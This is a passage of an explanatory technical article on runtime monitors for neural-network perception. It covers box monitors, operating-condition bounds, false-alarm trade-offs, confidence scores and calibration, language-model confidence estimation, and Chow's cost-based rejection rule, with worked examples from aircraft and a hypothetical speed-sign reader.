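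Even a small box can be mostly empty. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes this as a problem of precision. It explains that the method assumes nothing about how the values are distributed, but the box has to enclose all of them, so one odd training image can make it much larger. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) presents a variant that measures how well the training data fill each box and adds a third verdict, "uncertain", to acceptance and rejection.

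A box monitor checks the model's internal values, so it can catch errors even when the image looks normal. It misses an error when a misleading image produces internal values like those from a genuine one. For example, if a sticker makes a 50 speed-limit sign look like an 80, the internal values may well fall within the box for 80.

### Three ways to set a bound

The bounds in these checks come mainly from physics, a hazard analysis or the training data. NASA's taxiing aircraft illustrates how differently these three kinds of bounds work.

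Physics gives the most dependable bounds. An aircraft rolling at 5 m/s can't move sideways faster than that, whatever the runway or network, and retraining doesn't change this. But such bounds are often too loose to be much use. A taxiing aircraft normally moves sideways far more slowly, so an estimate of its sideways motion can be badly wrong and still fall within the bound.

A hazard analysis starts from the harm, in this case an aircraft leaving the runway. One of the NASA rules is that the aircraft must not spend more than 10 seconds near the right-hand edge while pointing further right. This bound is tied directly to safety, but the monitor applies it to the network's own estimates. If the network wrongly places the aircraft on the centre line, the monitor raises no alarm even as the aircraft nears the edge. He and Schumann therefore also use readings from a navigation system such as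 GPS, though they don't treat these as verified either.

The easiest way to set limits is to use the smallest and largest values in the training data, because software can do this for thousands of variables that nobody understands. If a new value comes from the same distribution as *n* earlier independent ones, each of the *n* + 1 values is equally likely to be the largest or the smallest. The chance that the new one falls outside the old range is therefore 2 ÷ (*n* + 1), or 0.2 per cent after 999 images. But a check that rejects an image when any of 100 independent numbers is outside its range would reject 18 per cent of normal images. In practice the numbers tend to rise and fall together, which lowers this percentage.

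The larger difficulty is that a model doesn't necessarily fail where its training data end. One NASA network was trained only on images from 9 am, so a bound based on that data would have restricted it to about that time of day. In simulated runs, it worked even better around noon and got worse after 2 pm, when the aircraft's own shadow fell across the runway. For this network, He and Schumann set the permitted hours at 9 am to 2.30 pm.

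That bound comes from testing the model beyond its training data, which is usually worth the effort. Kaakai and Raffi set the weld inspector's brightness range the same way, by altering images until the model's performance dropped sharply. However, testing takes time (each NASA run took about three minutes), and the result holds only for the conditions tested. For example, the shadow would fall differently at the same hour on a runway that points in another direction.

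### Values that are plausible and wrong

Suppose the hypothetical sign reader misreads a 50 sign as 80 in good daylight. The table shows what each kind of check would do.

| Check | Result for a 50 read as 80 |
|---|---|
| Is 80 a limit used on road signs? | Passes |
| Is the car on a public road in daylight? | Passes |
| Do successive frames agree? | Passes if the model makes the same mistake each time |
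| Does a laser detect a sign there? | Passes |
| Does the map give the same limit? | Fails, if the map is up to date |
| Are brightness and the other image properties normal? | Passes |
| Are the internal numbers normal for an 80? | Depends on how closely they resemble those of a real 80 |

The check in the first row may never reject anything, because many sign-recognition models can output only values from a fixed list of real speed limits. It helps only if the model reads each digit separately and so could output a value that is not a real limit, such as 88.

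A range check can reject only values that no sign could show. It catches more errors if the range depends on the situation. For example, a monitor that rejects any reading above 50 where the map marks a village would catch a 30 misread as 80, but not a 30 misread as 50. If one misreading in ten is plausible for the road, these checks miss at least 10 per cent of errors, four times what the error budget allows. To catch the rest, the monitor needs evidence about the individual reading, such as the speed limit on the map or a good confidence score.

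### How false alarms add up

Engineers can cover more kinds of error by adding checks and rejecting any output that fails one of them, but each added check can also reject more correct outputs. If ten independent checks each flag 1 per cent of correct outputs, the chance that a correct output passes them all is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4 per cent, so the monitor rejects about 9.6 per cent of correct outputs.

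If ten checks each wrongly flag 1 per cent of correct outputs, the total false-alarm rate depends on how much the checks overlap. It is 1 per cent if all ten flag the same outputs and 10 per cent if no two flag the same output. Overlap keeps false alarms down, but checks that raise the same false alarms are also unlikely to catch different errors.

To hold the total false-alarm rate at 1 per cent with ten independent checks, the engineers would have to limit each check to about 0.1 per cent, which would require wider bounds and miss more errors. They could instead reject an output only when at least two checks fail. That cuts false alarms to 0.4 per cent, but the monitor then accepts any error that only one check can detect. For example, if only the map comparison catches a 50 read as 80, the monitor accepts the misreading.

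Cameras produce so many images that even a low rate of false alarms per frame leads to frequent alarms, so the NASA monitor tolerates brief, infrequent violations. Waiting for a violation to persist delays the response. This delay is easier to accept at taxiing speed than during a landing, when an aircraft flying at 70 m/s covers 140 metres in two seconds.

### Three monitors on a landing aircraft

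Dario and colleagues' runway experiment (2026) is a useful test of these ideas because it measures three kinds of check, separately and together, on the same model and images. The model draws a rectangle around the runway in a camera image, and other software can use that rectangle to work out the aircraft's position.

The operating-condition monitor checks six measurements of the aircraft's position and attitude, which in a real aircraft would come from GPS and motion sensors:

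| Measurement | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

The design domain also requires clear daylight and a fully visible runway, but the data don't include the weather, so the monitor can't check weather conditions. Only 64 per cent of the 12,212 available synthetic training images lay inside these ranges. Dario and colleagues discarded the rest and trained the model on 6,410 images of 22 runways, keeping 1,458 images of five other runways for validation.

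The input monitor measures the four image properties from the German design and rejects an image if any of them is too extreme. The cut-off is a quantile, a value beyond which only a small share (for instance, 1 per cent) of the training images lies. The box monitor uses the layer just before the output.

They tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted a rectangle as correct only if its overlap with the true one was at least 70 per cent of the area the two covered together. Some of the errors would count as correct under the usual requirement of 50 per cent. The table's middle three columns are percentages of all images. The last column, calculated from their results, gives the error rate among the images that the monitors accepted.

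| Monitors | Wrong and rejected | Wrong and accepted | Correct but rejected | Error rate of accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Input | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Box | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| Operating conditions and input | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Operating conditions and box | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
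| Input and box | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 18.0 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Together, the three monitors had a false-alarm rate of 31.1 per cent, almost what independent checks would produce. Applying the multiplication used for the ten checks to the monitors' separate results predicts 32.2 per cent.

Dario and colleagues note that the errors caught by each of the three monitors also nearly add up to the total caught by all three together, and take this as a sign that the monitors complement each other. The last column supports a less favourable reading. Rejecting 41 per cent of the images at random would have caught errors on about 8.2 per cent of all images, not far short of the 9.7 per cent that the three monitors caught. The output was still wrong on 17.7 per cent of accepted images. The box monitor alone had almost the same error rate, 18.1 per cent, while rejecting about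 a quarter as many images.

On these ordinary images, the operating-condition and input monitors chose little better than chance. This isn't quite a fair test, because they are meant to stop the model from working in conditions for which nobody has evidence, even though a model can do well in such conditions. A fairer test would need images that are unusual in a way that matters.

#### Corrupted images

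Dario and colleagues therefore degraded the test images with brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and random (Gaussian) noise, each at three strengths. The operating-condition monitor can't respond to any of these because they don't change the aircraft's position or attitude. The table gives the results for mild corruption and one medium case as percentages of all images.

| Corruption | Model wrong | Rejected by the input monitor | Wrong and accepted, input monitor | Wrong and accepted, box monitor |
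|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild brightness | 28.1 | 81.0 | 4.3 | 21.5 |
| Mild defocus blur | 24.6 | 34.0 | 17.3 | 19.2 |
| Mild fog | 24.2 | 40.0 | 15.3 | 19.2 |
| Mild Gaussian noise | 31.9 | 99.8 | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| Mild frosted blur | 27.2 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.3 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 19.4 | 32.7 | 32.6 |

With mild Gaussian noise, the input monitor rejected nearly every image, although the model still handled 68 per cent of them correctly. With medium frosted-glass blur, the model did worse, but the monitor rejected only 19.4 per cent of the images, about the same share as without any corruption. Noise probably affects the four properties strongly because it makes neighbouring pixels differ, which raises the edge amount, while frosted-glass blur evidently changes them little. The monitor's rejection rate is therefore a poor guide to how badly the model is doing.

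The box monitor seldom reacted to either. With mild noise it caught only about an eighth of the model's errors, compared with a fifth on clean images, probably in part because it examines the numbers behind each detection, and a model that fails to find the runway produces no detection. Dario and colleagues recommend using the input monitor to remove clearly abnormal images, then the box monitor on the rest. With medium frosted blur, however, even the two together accepted wrong outputs on 27.5 per cent of all images.

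They consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corrupted images because such images are rare. This is reasonable for fog, which lies outside the model's design domain. It is less convincing for noise from a slightly faulty camera. That noise would affect every image until someone repaired the camera, so the aircraft would lose the runway detector for the whole approach. For ordinary images, they found availability too low for safety-critical use, and they describe the number of false alarms as a major unsolved problem for all three kinds of monitor.

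### Designs that keep working after an alarm

The NASA design reduces the disruption from an alarm by giving the aircraft alternatives. It has two networks for the same task, and when the active one breaks a rule, the monitor checks whether the other is suitable. The monitor switches to a simpler, verified fallback only if neither network is suitable.

He and Schumann show how this helps when there is dirt on the lens. In simulation, one network performed better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the image. The other was less accurate but less sensitive to dirt. The monitor therefore switches to the second network when dirt appears in one of those parts, and the aircraft keeps taxiing. Another rule keeps the monitor from switching back and forth too often.

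Switching between the networks works because the simulations showed where each one is weak. It would not help if both networks failed on the same images. He and Schumann do not report rates of missed errors or false alarms, so readers cannot compare their monitor directly with the one for landing aircraft.

Torens and colleagues tested the German monitor in flight. In October 2022 they flew a six-rotor drone twelve times over an airfield near Cochstedt, with mannequins in place of people, and recorded 6,993 images. They deliberately left the model's permitted range by flying at 10 and 80 metres, reaching 15 m/s and tilting the camera by 45 degrees. On the last flight they put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the picture. They conclude that monitoring the operating conditions can support performance and safety.

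In these tests, the system sent the video to an operator on the ground with the detections and any warnings drawn on it, and the drone didn't act on the alarms itself. The monitor ran on the same computer as the model, so one hardware fault could have disabled both. Torens and colleagues acknowledge that certification would require separate hardware.

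## Measuring confidence in an output

When the hypothetical speed-sign reader misreads a 50 as 80 in good daylight, the wrong value passes almost every check for reasonable values. To catch the error, the monitor needs a confidence score, a number that tends to be lower for wrong outputs than for correct ones. Engineers can calculate one from the model's output, from its internal values, or by comparing several answers to the same input. These scores respond to different problems, and a threshold set for one cannot be used for another.

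### Scores from the model's output

A classifier first produces one number per class, called a logit, which can take any value. Softmax then rescales the logits *z*:

Probability of class *i* = exp(*zᵢ*) ÷ sum of exp(*zⱼ*) over all classes

Suppose the sign reader can return only three speed limits, and its logits for an image are 4 for 80, 2 for 50 and 0 for 30. The exponentials of the logits are 54.6, 7.4 and 1.0, which add up to 63.0. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The simplest confidence score is the largest of these, called the maximum softmax probability. Here it is 0.867, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.8 accepts the reading.

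Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, while the energy score also reflects how large they are overall. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) defines the energy score as the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, which for this image is ln(63.0) = 4.14. The table compares the two scores on three sets of logits.

| Logits for 80, 50 and 30 | Maximum softmax probability | Energy score |
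|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | 4.14 |
| 1, −1, −3 | 0.867 | 1.14 |
| 12, 6, 0 | 0.998 | 12.00 |

Low logits for every class can mean that the image contains little of what the model learned to recognise. An energy threshold of 3 would reject the reading in the second row, but a softmax threshold cannot distinguish it from the first. If an unusual image triples the logits, as in the third row, both scores rise. This can easily happen, because the logits of many common networks keep growing as an input moves away from the training data.

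Both scores require almost no computation. Ferreira and colleagues found that scores of this kind show promise for detecting unfamiliar, degraded and manipulated images but appear to be worse at detecting the model's actual errors, which are the most important for a safety monitor to catch.

### Distance from typical internal values

The Mahalanobis distance uses the same internal values as a box monitor. Engineers calculate the average values *μ* for each class and a matrix *Σ* that describes how the values vary together. For a new image with internal values *x*:

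Distance = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*))

The score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average, and the monitor rejects an output when this distance is too large. The distance uses a covariance matrix to measure each deviation against the usual spread. If two uncorrelated values have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 2 in the first gives a distance of 2. A deviation of only 0.5 in the second gives a distance of 5.

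This score can detect the tripled logits if the internal values behind them are also extreme. However, it assumes that each class forms a single bell-shaped cluster. In the earlier box monitor example, the internal values for an 80 sign formed two clusters, one by day and one at night. With equal numbers of day and night images, the average would lie in the empty space between the clusters. An image with exactly the average values would have a distance of zero and get the best possible score.

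### Disagreement and repeated runs

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task. If four of five networks classify a speed-limit sign as 80 and one classifies it as 50, the agreement is 0.8. An error caused by chance in one network's training often won't appear in the others. This method requires training and running all five networks.

Monte Carlo dropout measures how much a single network's answers vary when random parts of it are switched off. Dropout is a training technique that switches off different parts at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers leave it on during operation and run the same image many times. If 20 runs give the label "80" a probability between 0.85 and 0.89, the answer is stable. If the probabilities range from 0.30 to 0.99, the answer depends heavily on which parts of the network were active.

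All 20 runs use the same trained network, so they can repeat the same mistake, and they also take time. Ferreira and colleagues concluded in 2024 that approximate methods of this kind were either too slow for real-time use or too unreliable for safety-critical systems, though they expected rapid progress.

### Noisy data and lack of knowledge

Researchers distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, as when fog hides the digits on a sign. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, as when the training data contained no signs of a certain design. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

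An ensemble can help to separate them. Suppose two networks have to decide between 50 and 80:

| | Foggy sign | Unfamiliar sign |
|---|---|---|
| First network's probabilities for 50 and 80 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| Second network's probabilities | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 |
| Average probabilities | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Entropy of the average | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of each network | 1 bit | 0 bits |
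| Difference, due to disagreement | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. The average probabilities are identical for both signs, so a score based on them can't distinguish the two cases. The last row differs because each network spreads its probability across different answers for the sign in fog, whereas for the unfamiliar sign each network gives a high probability to one answer, but the networks disagree on which.

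The right fallback depends on whether the uncertainty comes from a poor image or from a gap in training. If fog obscures a sign, a car that slows down will get a clearer image as it approaches. Getting closer may not help with an unfamiliar sign, so the car would do better to consult a map or ask the driver. An ensemble can fail to detect the second kind of uncertainty, because networks with similar training data can give the same wrong answer for a sign that none of them has learned.

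### Calibration

A monitor can work with any score that separates correct from wrong outputs, but a calibrated score is easier to interpret. If a score of 0.9 means that nine in ten outputs with that score are correct, engineers can compare it directly with an error budget. To check calibration, they group labelled outputs into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct outputs. The table shows invented results for 1,000 readings by the sign reader on rainy evenings.

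| Confidence | Readings | Average confidence | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 140 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Above 0.9 | 700 | 0.96 | 630 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of readings in each bin:

(100 ÷ 1,000) × 0.10 + (200 ÷ 1,000) × 0.10 + (700 ÷ 1,000) × 0.06 = 0.072

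The scores are too high in every bin. An engineer who trusted them and accepted every reading scored above 0.9 would expect 4 per cent of the accepted readings to be wrong, but 10 per cent actually are. The bin with the smallest gap has the most serious consequence because the monitor accepts every reading in it.

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, add a measure that counts only overconfidence: the largest amount by which confidence exceeds the share of correct readings in any bin, which is 0.10 in the example. They also warn that a monitor could "cheat" on calibration. In the example, 82 per cent of all readings are correct, so a constant score of 0.82 would have zero calibration error but couldn't separate wrong readings from correct ones.

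### Temperature scaling

Overconfidence is often easy to reduce with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number *T*, the temperature, before softmax. Engineers choose the *T* that makes the new probabilities best fit labelled data that the model didn't train on. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence.

With *T* = 2, the sign reader's logits change from 4, 2 and 0 to 2, 1 and 0, and its probabilities change from 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 to 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The reading is still 80, but a monitor with a threshold of 0.8 now rejects it.

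With only two classes, temperature scaling changes the scores without changing their order. The larger probability depends only on the gap *d* between the two logits:

Confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*d* ÷ *T*))

A larger gap gives a higher confidence at every temperature, so changing the temperature doesn't change how the outputs rank. A confidence of 0.9 at *T* = 1 corresponds to a gap of 2.2, and at *T* = 2 the same gap gives 0.75. A threshold of 0.75 after scaling therefore accepts the same outputs as 0.9 did before. If the engineers leave the threshold at 0.9, the monitor will reject many outputs it used to accept, although the model's answers haven't changed.

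With three or more classes, scaling can also change the order in which inputs rank by confidence. A second sign with logits of 4, 2.2 and −6 has a confidence of 0.858 before scaling, slightly below the first sign's 0.867. At *T* = 2 its confidence is 0.708, above the first sign's 0.665. The order changes because a higher temperature gives more weight to unlikely classes, and the first sign has a more plausible third option. For such a model, engineers can't simply convert the old threshold and have to set it again on labelled data.

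### Ranking errors and choosing a cut-off

Studies of monitors usually report how well a score ranks outputs. The most common measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scores.

A score can rank outputs perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If three correct outputs score 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 and two wrong ones score 0.96 and 0.95, the AUROC is 1, yet the scores overstate the chance that the last two are correct. Dividing every score by ten would leave the AUROC at 1 but put every score below 0.1, even though three of the five outputs are correct.

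The AUROC also averages over all possible thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Suppose the invented sign reader's monitor has to catch 97.5 per cent of misreadings, and its developers can choose between two scores:

- With score A, 90 per cent of wrong readings score below every correct one, and the other 10 per cent score above every correct one.
- With score B, the wrong readings are spread evenly among the lowest-scoring fifth of the correct ones.

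Both scores have an AUROC of 0.90. The monitor meets the requirement with score B by rejecting 19.5 per cent of correct readings, but with score A it has to reject all of them. If the requirement were relaxed to 90 per cent, score A would cause no false alarms.

Even with a good score, choosing a threshold can go wrong. Dang and colleagues note that a high AUROC suggests that a good threshold exists but doesn't ensure that it is easy to find. When they chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 score, the monitor rejected every test image in 116 of 864 experiments. The following sections explain how to set thresholds using the costs of errors and statistical guarantees instead.

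### Combining scores with SPROUT

No single score responds to every kind of error, so combining several seems natural. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) presents SPROUT, a monitor that calculates up to nine kinds of uncertainty measure. Two come from the model's own probabilities. Others check whether the input looks normal, whether the model gives similar inputs the same answer, and whether other classifiers agree with it. A second classifier, the adjudicator, uses all these measures to accept or reject the output.

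The adjudicator learns from records of which outputs were wrong. It takes only the uncertainty measures as input, not the original data, so engineers can train it on some tasks and apply it to others. The researchers used 31 tabular datasets, for tasks such as detecting network attacks and predicting hard-drive failures, and four image datasets. For most of the tabular tests, they trained the adjudicator on 26 datasets, tested it on the other five, and repeated this with different selections.

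SPROUT's best result was with logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on a dataset of network attacks. The classifier alone got 22.63 per cent of cases wrong. SPROUT rejected 22.64 per cent of its outputs and left no errors among the rest, so about one output in 10,000 was correct but rejected. For AlexNet, an older image network, on photographs of food, SPROUT caught about 80 per cent of errors, reducing accepted errors from 16.69 to 3.28 per cent of all images. It caught few errors on photographs of flowers and facial expressions.

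In the adjudicator for ordinary tabular tasks, measures of agreement with other classifiers had 87 per cent of the total importance and the model's own probabilities had 6 per cent. For images, the shares were 59 and 33 per cent. These figures describe how the adjudicator used the measures, which isn't quite the same as how many errors it would miss without them.

The comparison classifiers included XGBoost, which is usually much stronger than logistic regression on tabular data. If a checker is better than the model it checks, engineers could probably get much of the benefit by replacing the model. The flower and face results are a better guide to what happens when the checkers have the same difficulties as the model. SPROUT also made classification four to five times slower, which could rule it out for a fast-moving vehicle.

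### Composing the confidence of several monitors

SPROUT learns from data how to combine its measures, whereas Ruchkin and colleagues' framework, CoCo, uses logic and probability. CoCo suits a system that engineers have proved safe under certain assumptions, such as a suitable starting position and limited sensor noise. For each assumption, a monitor estimates the probability that it holds, and CoCo combines these estimates into a confidence that the proof still applies.

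If the system needs both of two assumptions, the simplest combination is to multiply. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Ruchkin and colleagues prove a limit on the calibration error of this product, under these conditions:

- Engineers know the logical formula that connects the assumptions to safety.
- Each monitor's calibration error has a known upper limit.
- Once the combined confidence is known, learning whether one assumption holds reveals nothing about the other.
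- Each monitor already reflects everything that the combined confidence reveals about its own assumption.
- Knowing the combined confidence doesn't make the individual confidences more variable.

The proof covers only two monitors, and its limit on the error can be loose. If each monitor has a worst-case calibration error of 0.05 and a variance of 0.04, the formula guarantees only that the average error is at most 0.14, which is far too imprecise for an error budget of 5 in 10,000. The result can predict safety, as well as whether the proof is valid, only if broken assumptions usually lead to failure.

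Independence is the condition most likely to fail in practice, because components can share a cause of failure, as ReSonAte's barriers can. Suppose two sensors each work with probability 0.9 and always fail together. The system then works with probability 0.9, whether it needs both sensors or only one. If it needs both, assuming independence gives 0.81, which underestimates reliability, the safer error. If it needs only one, assuming independence gives 0.99, so the system fails ten times as often as predicted.

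The researchers tested CoCo on two simulated systems, an underpowered car climbing a hill and an underwater vehicle following a pipeline. For the car, the separate monitors predicted safety with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.67, while their product reached 0.78. The product's calibration error was 0.13, compared with 0.29 and 0.24 for the separate monitors. For the underwater vehicle, the product's AUROC was 0.82, only slightly above the better monitor's 0.80.

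Ruchkin and colleagues then recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence. This kept the underwater vehicle's combined score from overstating safety at any confidence level, but the car's score still overstated it by up to 0.18, mostly at confidences above 0.9. They suggest using such a score as an early warning and leaving the final safety decision to something else.

### Confidence in language models

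A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, and it can give the same answer in many different wordings. That makes its confidence harder to measure than a classifier's. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts the methods into three families:

- Token probabilities measure how likely the model was to produce the answer's tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36. Long answers would always score low on this basis, so researchers often take the geometric mean, here 0.71.
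- Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model produces when a prompt asks how likely its answer is to be correct.
- Agreement comes from sampling several answers to the same question. If seven out of ten have the same meaning, the score is 0.7.

A model can be well calibrated by one of these measures and badly by another, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. People who use a chatbot mostly see stated confidence and hedging. A monitor with access to the token probabilities can use those as well.

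#### How well the scores predict errors

Researchers disagree about which score is best, partly because they measure it differently. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five fairly small open models on four question sets. They kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it when they read the token probabilities.

| Score for the same answers | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
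|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token probability after the question alone | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 | 0.308 |

Stated confidence ranks answers better than token probability in one comparison and worse in the other. The two token scores have almost the same calibration error, although one ranks answers far better. The average token score rose from 0.149 to 0.732 when the prompt changed, so a threshold of 0.5 could reject most answers under one prompt and accept most of the same answers under the other. Engineers should therefore treat the prompt as part of the monitor and set the threshold again whenever they change the prompt.

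In one comparison in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.58. Perplexity, which is based on token probabilities, reached 0.71, and BSDetector, which combines agreement among sampled answers with the model's assessment of its own answer, reached 0.72. All three were badly calibrated, with errors of 0.63, 0.74 and 0.57 respectively. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, 2025) compared 80 models on a difficult multiple-choice test and found that confidence expressed in words performed better than both stated numbers and token probabilities.

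Stated confidence values also tend to cluster on a few numbers, which leaves an engineer few useful places to set a threshold. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) addresses this by averaging the possible digits of the stated confidence, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. With Qwen3-32B, this raised the AUROC by 0.9 percentage points over ordinary stated confidence and by 4.7 over token probabilities, using 1.7 times the baseline compute. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning for calibration also raised the AUROC of a similar digit-based score, from 0.836 to 0.877.

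More capable models aren't necessarily better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, 2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some unanswerable, and scored their stated probabilities with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and always stating 0.5 would score 0.25. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing.

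### Confident mistakes

Critics object that confidence scores fail on the most dangerous errors, the ones the model makes with high confidence, and they are right about scores that come from the model alone. A stricter threshold hardly helps, because it would reject nearly every correct output before it caught these errors, as with score A in the sign-reader example. Sampling more answers doesn't help either if the model keeps repeating the same mistake. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves, stated confidence barely separated a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

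Comparing a model's answers with those of a second model can catch some errors that the first makes consistently. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examined questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. Llama3.1-70B, a larger model from another developer, consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of them. The comparison will also cause false alarms, because the second model will disagree with some correct answers.

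*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) scored each answer on a broad multiple-choice test by how improbable its tokens were under a second model. The average AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. Even at 0.73, a wrong answer would be ranked as more trustworthy than a correct one in about a quarter of comparisons.

*Verify when Uncertain* (2025) found that adding answers from a weaker second model could still improve error detection for Llama-3-70B on trivia questions. It estimated the best performance that any combination of the two models could reach, so a working monitor would probably gain less.

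For the invented sign reader, the independent check could be a digital map. Suppose a confidence score catches 80 per cent of misreadings, and the map catches 90 per cent of the rest. The monitor then misses 2 per cent of misreadings, within the 2.5 per cent that the error budget allows. But if many of the misreadings that the score misses happen at roadworks, where the map is out of date, the map might catch only half of them. The monitor would then miss 10 per cent, four times the limit. The developers therefore have to measure how well the map performs on the misreadings that the score misses, rather than rely on its accuracy on ordinary roads.

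## Choosing a threshold from the costs of errors and rejections

The invented sign reader's developers must choose how low the confidence score can fall before the monitor rejects a reading. One way is to compare the cost of acting on an error with the cost of a rejection. If the developers know both costs and the score is calibrated, a short formula gives the best threshold. They seldom know either cost exactly, and the usual substitutes for the formula contain assumptions about cost that are unrelated to harm.

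### Chow's rule

Let *p* be the probability that an output is correct, *E* the cost of acting on an error and *R* the cost of a rejection. Accepting the output has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *E*. Rejecting it costs *R*, whether or not the output was correct. Accepting is therefore cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *E* is less than *R*, which is the same as:

*p* > 1 − *R* ÷ *E*

Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970, sets the confidence threshold from the ratio of the cost of an error to the cost of a rejection. If a wrong speed limit costs ten times as much as a rejection, the threshold is 0.9, and if it costs 100 times as much, the threshold is 0.99. The costs can be in money, injuries or any other unit, as long as both use the same one.

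The cost of a rejection can also depend on the situation, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule for this case. Slowing down after a rejection costs little on an empty country road but may cost ten times as much on a busy motorway. If errors are equally costly on both roads, the monitor should use a lower threshold on the motorway.

Some errors are worse than others, and a single confidence threshold can't account for that. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) generalizes Chow's rule: reject an output when its expected loss is at least the cost of a rejection. Suppose the sign reader gives probabilities of 0.867 for 80, 0.117 for 50 and 0.016 for 30. Driving at 80 costs as much as 10 rejections if the true limit is 50, and as much as 100 if it is 30. The expected loss from accepting 80 is 0.117 × 10 + 0.016 ×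 100 ≈ 2.8 rejections, so the monitor should reject the reading.

Suppose instead that the reader gives 0.867 for 30, 0.117 for 50 and 0.016 for 80. Driving too slowly is less dangerous than driving too fast, and might be as bad as 2 rejections on a 50 road and 5 on an 80 road. The expected loss from accepting is about 0.3 rejections, so the monitor should accept. The right decision differs between the two readings even though their confidence is the same.

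### Three thresholds for the sign reader

The table shows invented results for 10,000 readings by the sign reader, 200 of them wrong. At 20 readings an hour, that is 500 hours of driving.

| Threshold | Errors caught | Missed errors | False alarms | Rejections per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 120 | 80 | 100 | 0.4 |
| 0.90 | 170 | 30 | 500 | 1.3 |
| 0.99 | 195 | 5 | 2,000 | 4.4 |

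Only the 0.99 threshold meets the error budget of 5 missed errors in 10,000 readings. At that threshold, the car would use its fallback about 4.4 times an hour, and nine in ten of those rejections would be false alarms.

To compare the thresholds by cost, the developers multiply the number of missed errors by the cost of an error and add the number of rejections, counting each as 1. The next table gives the totals.

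| Threshold | An error costs 5 | An error costs 10 | An error costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 1,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.70 | **620** | 1,020 | 8,220 |
| 0.90 | 820 | **970** | 3,670 |
| 0.99 | 2,220 | 2,245 | **2,695** |

Chow's rule gives thresholds of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99 for these costs. The three options don't include 0.8, and 0.70 has the lowest cost among them.

Each further reduction in errors requires more rejections than the last. A threshold of 0.70 catches 120 errors with 220 rejections, or 1.8 rejections per error. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 adds 9 rejections for each additional error caught, and raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 61. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) traces these diminishing returns to Chow, who showed that the threshold determines the slope of the trade-off between errors and rejections at any point.

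Developers can choose among the three thresholds without knowing the exact cost of an error. The 0.90 threshold has the lowest total cost if an error costs between 9 and 61 times as much as a rejection, so they don't need to determine whether the true figure is 20 or 40.

### When the fallback causes harm

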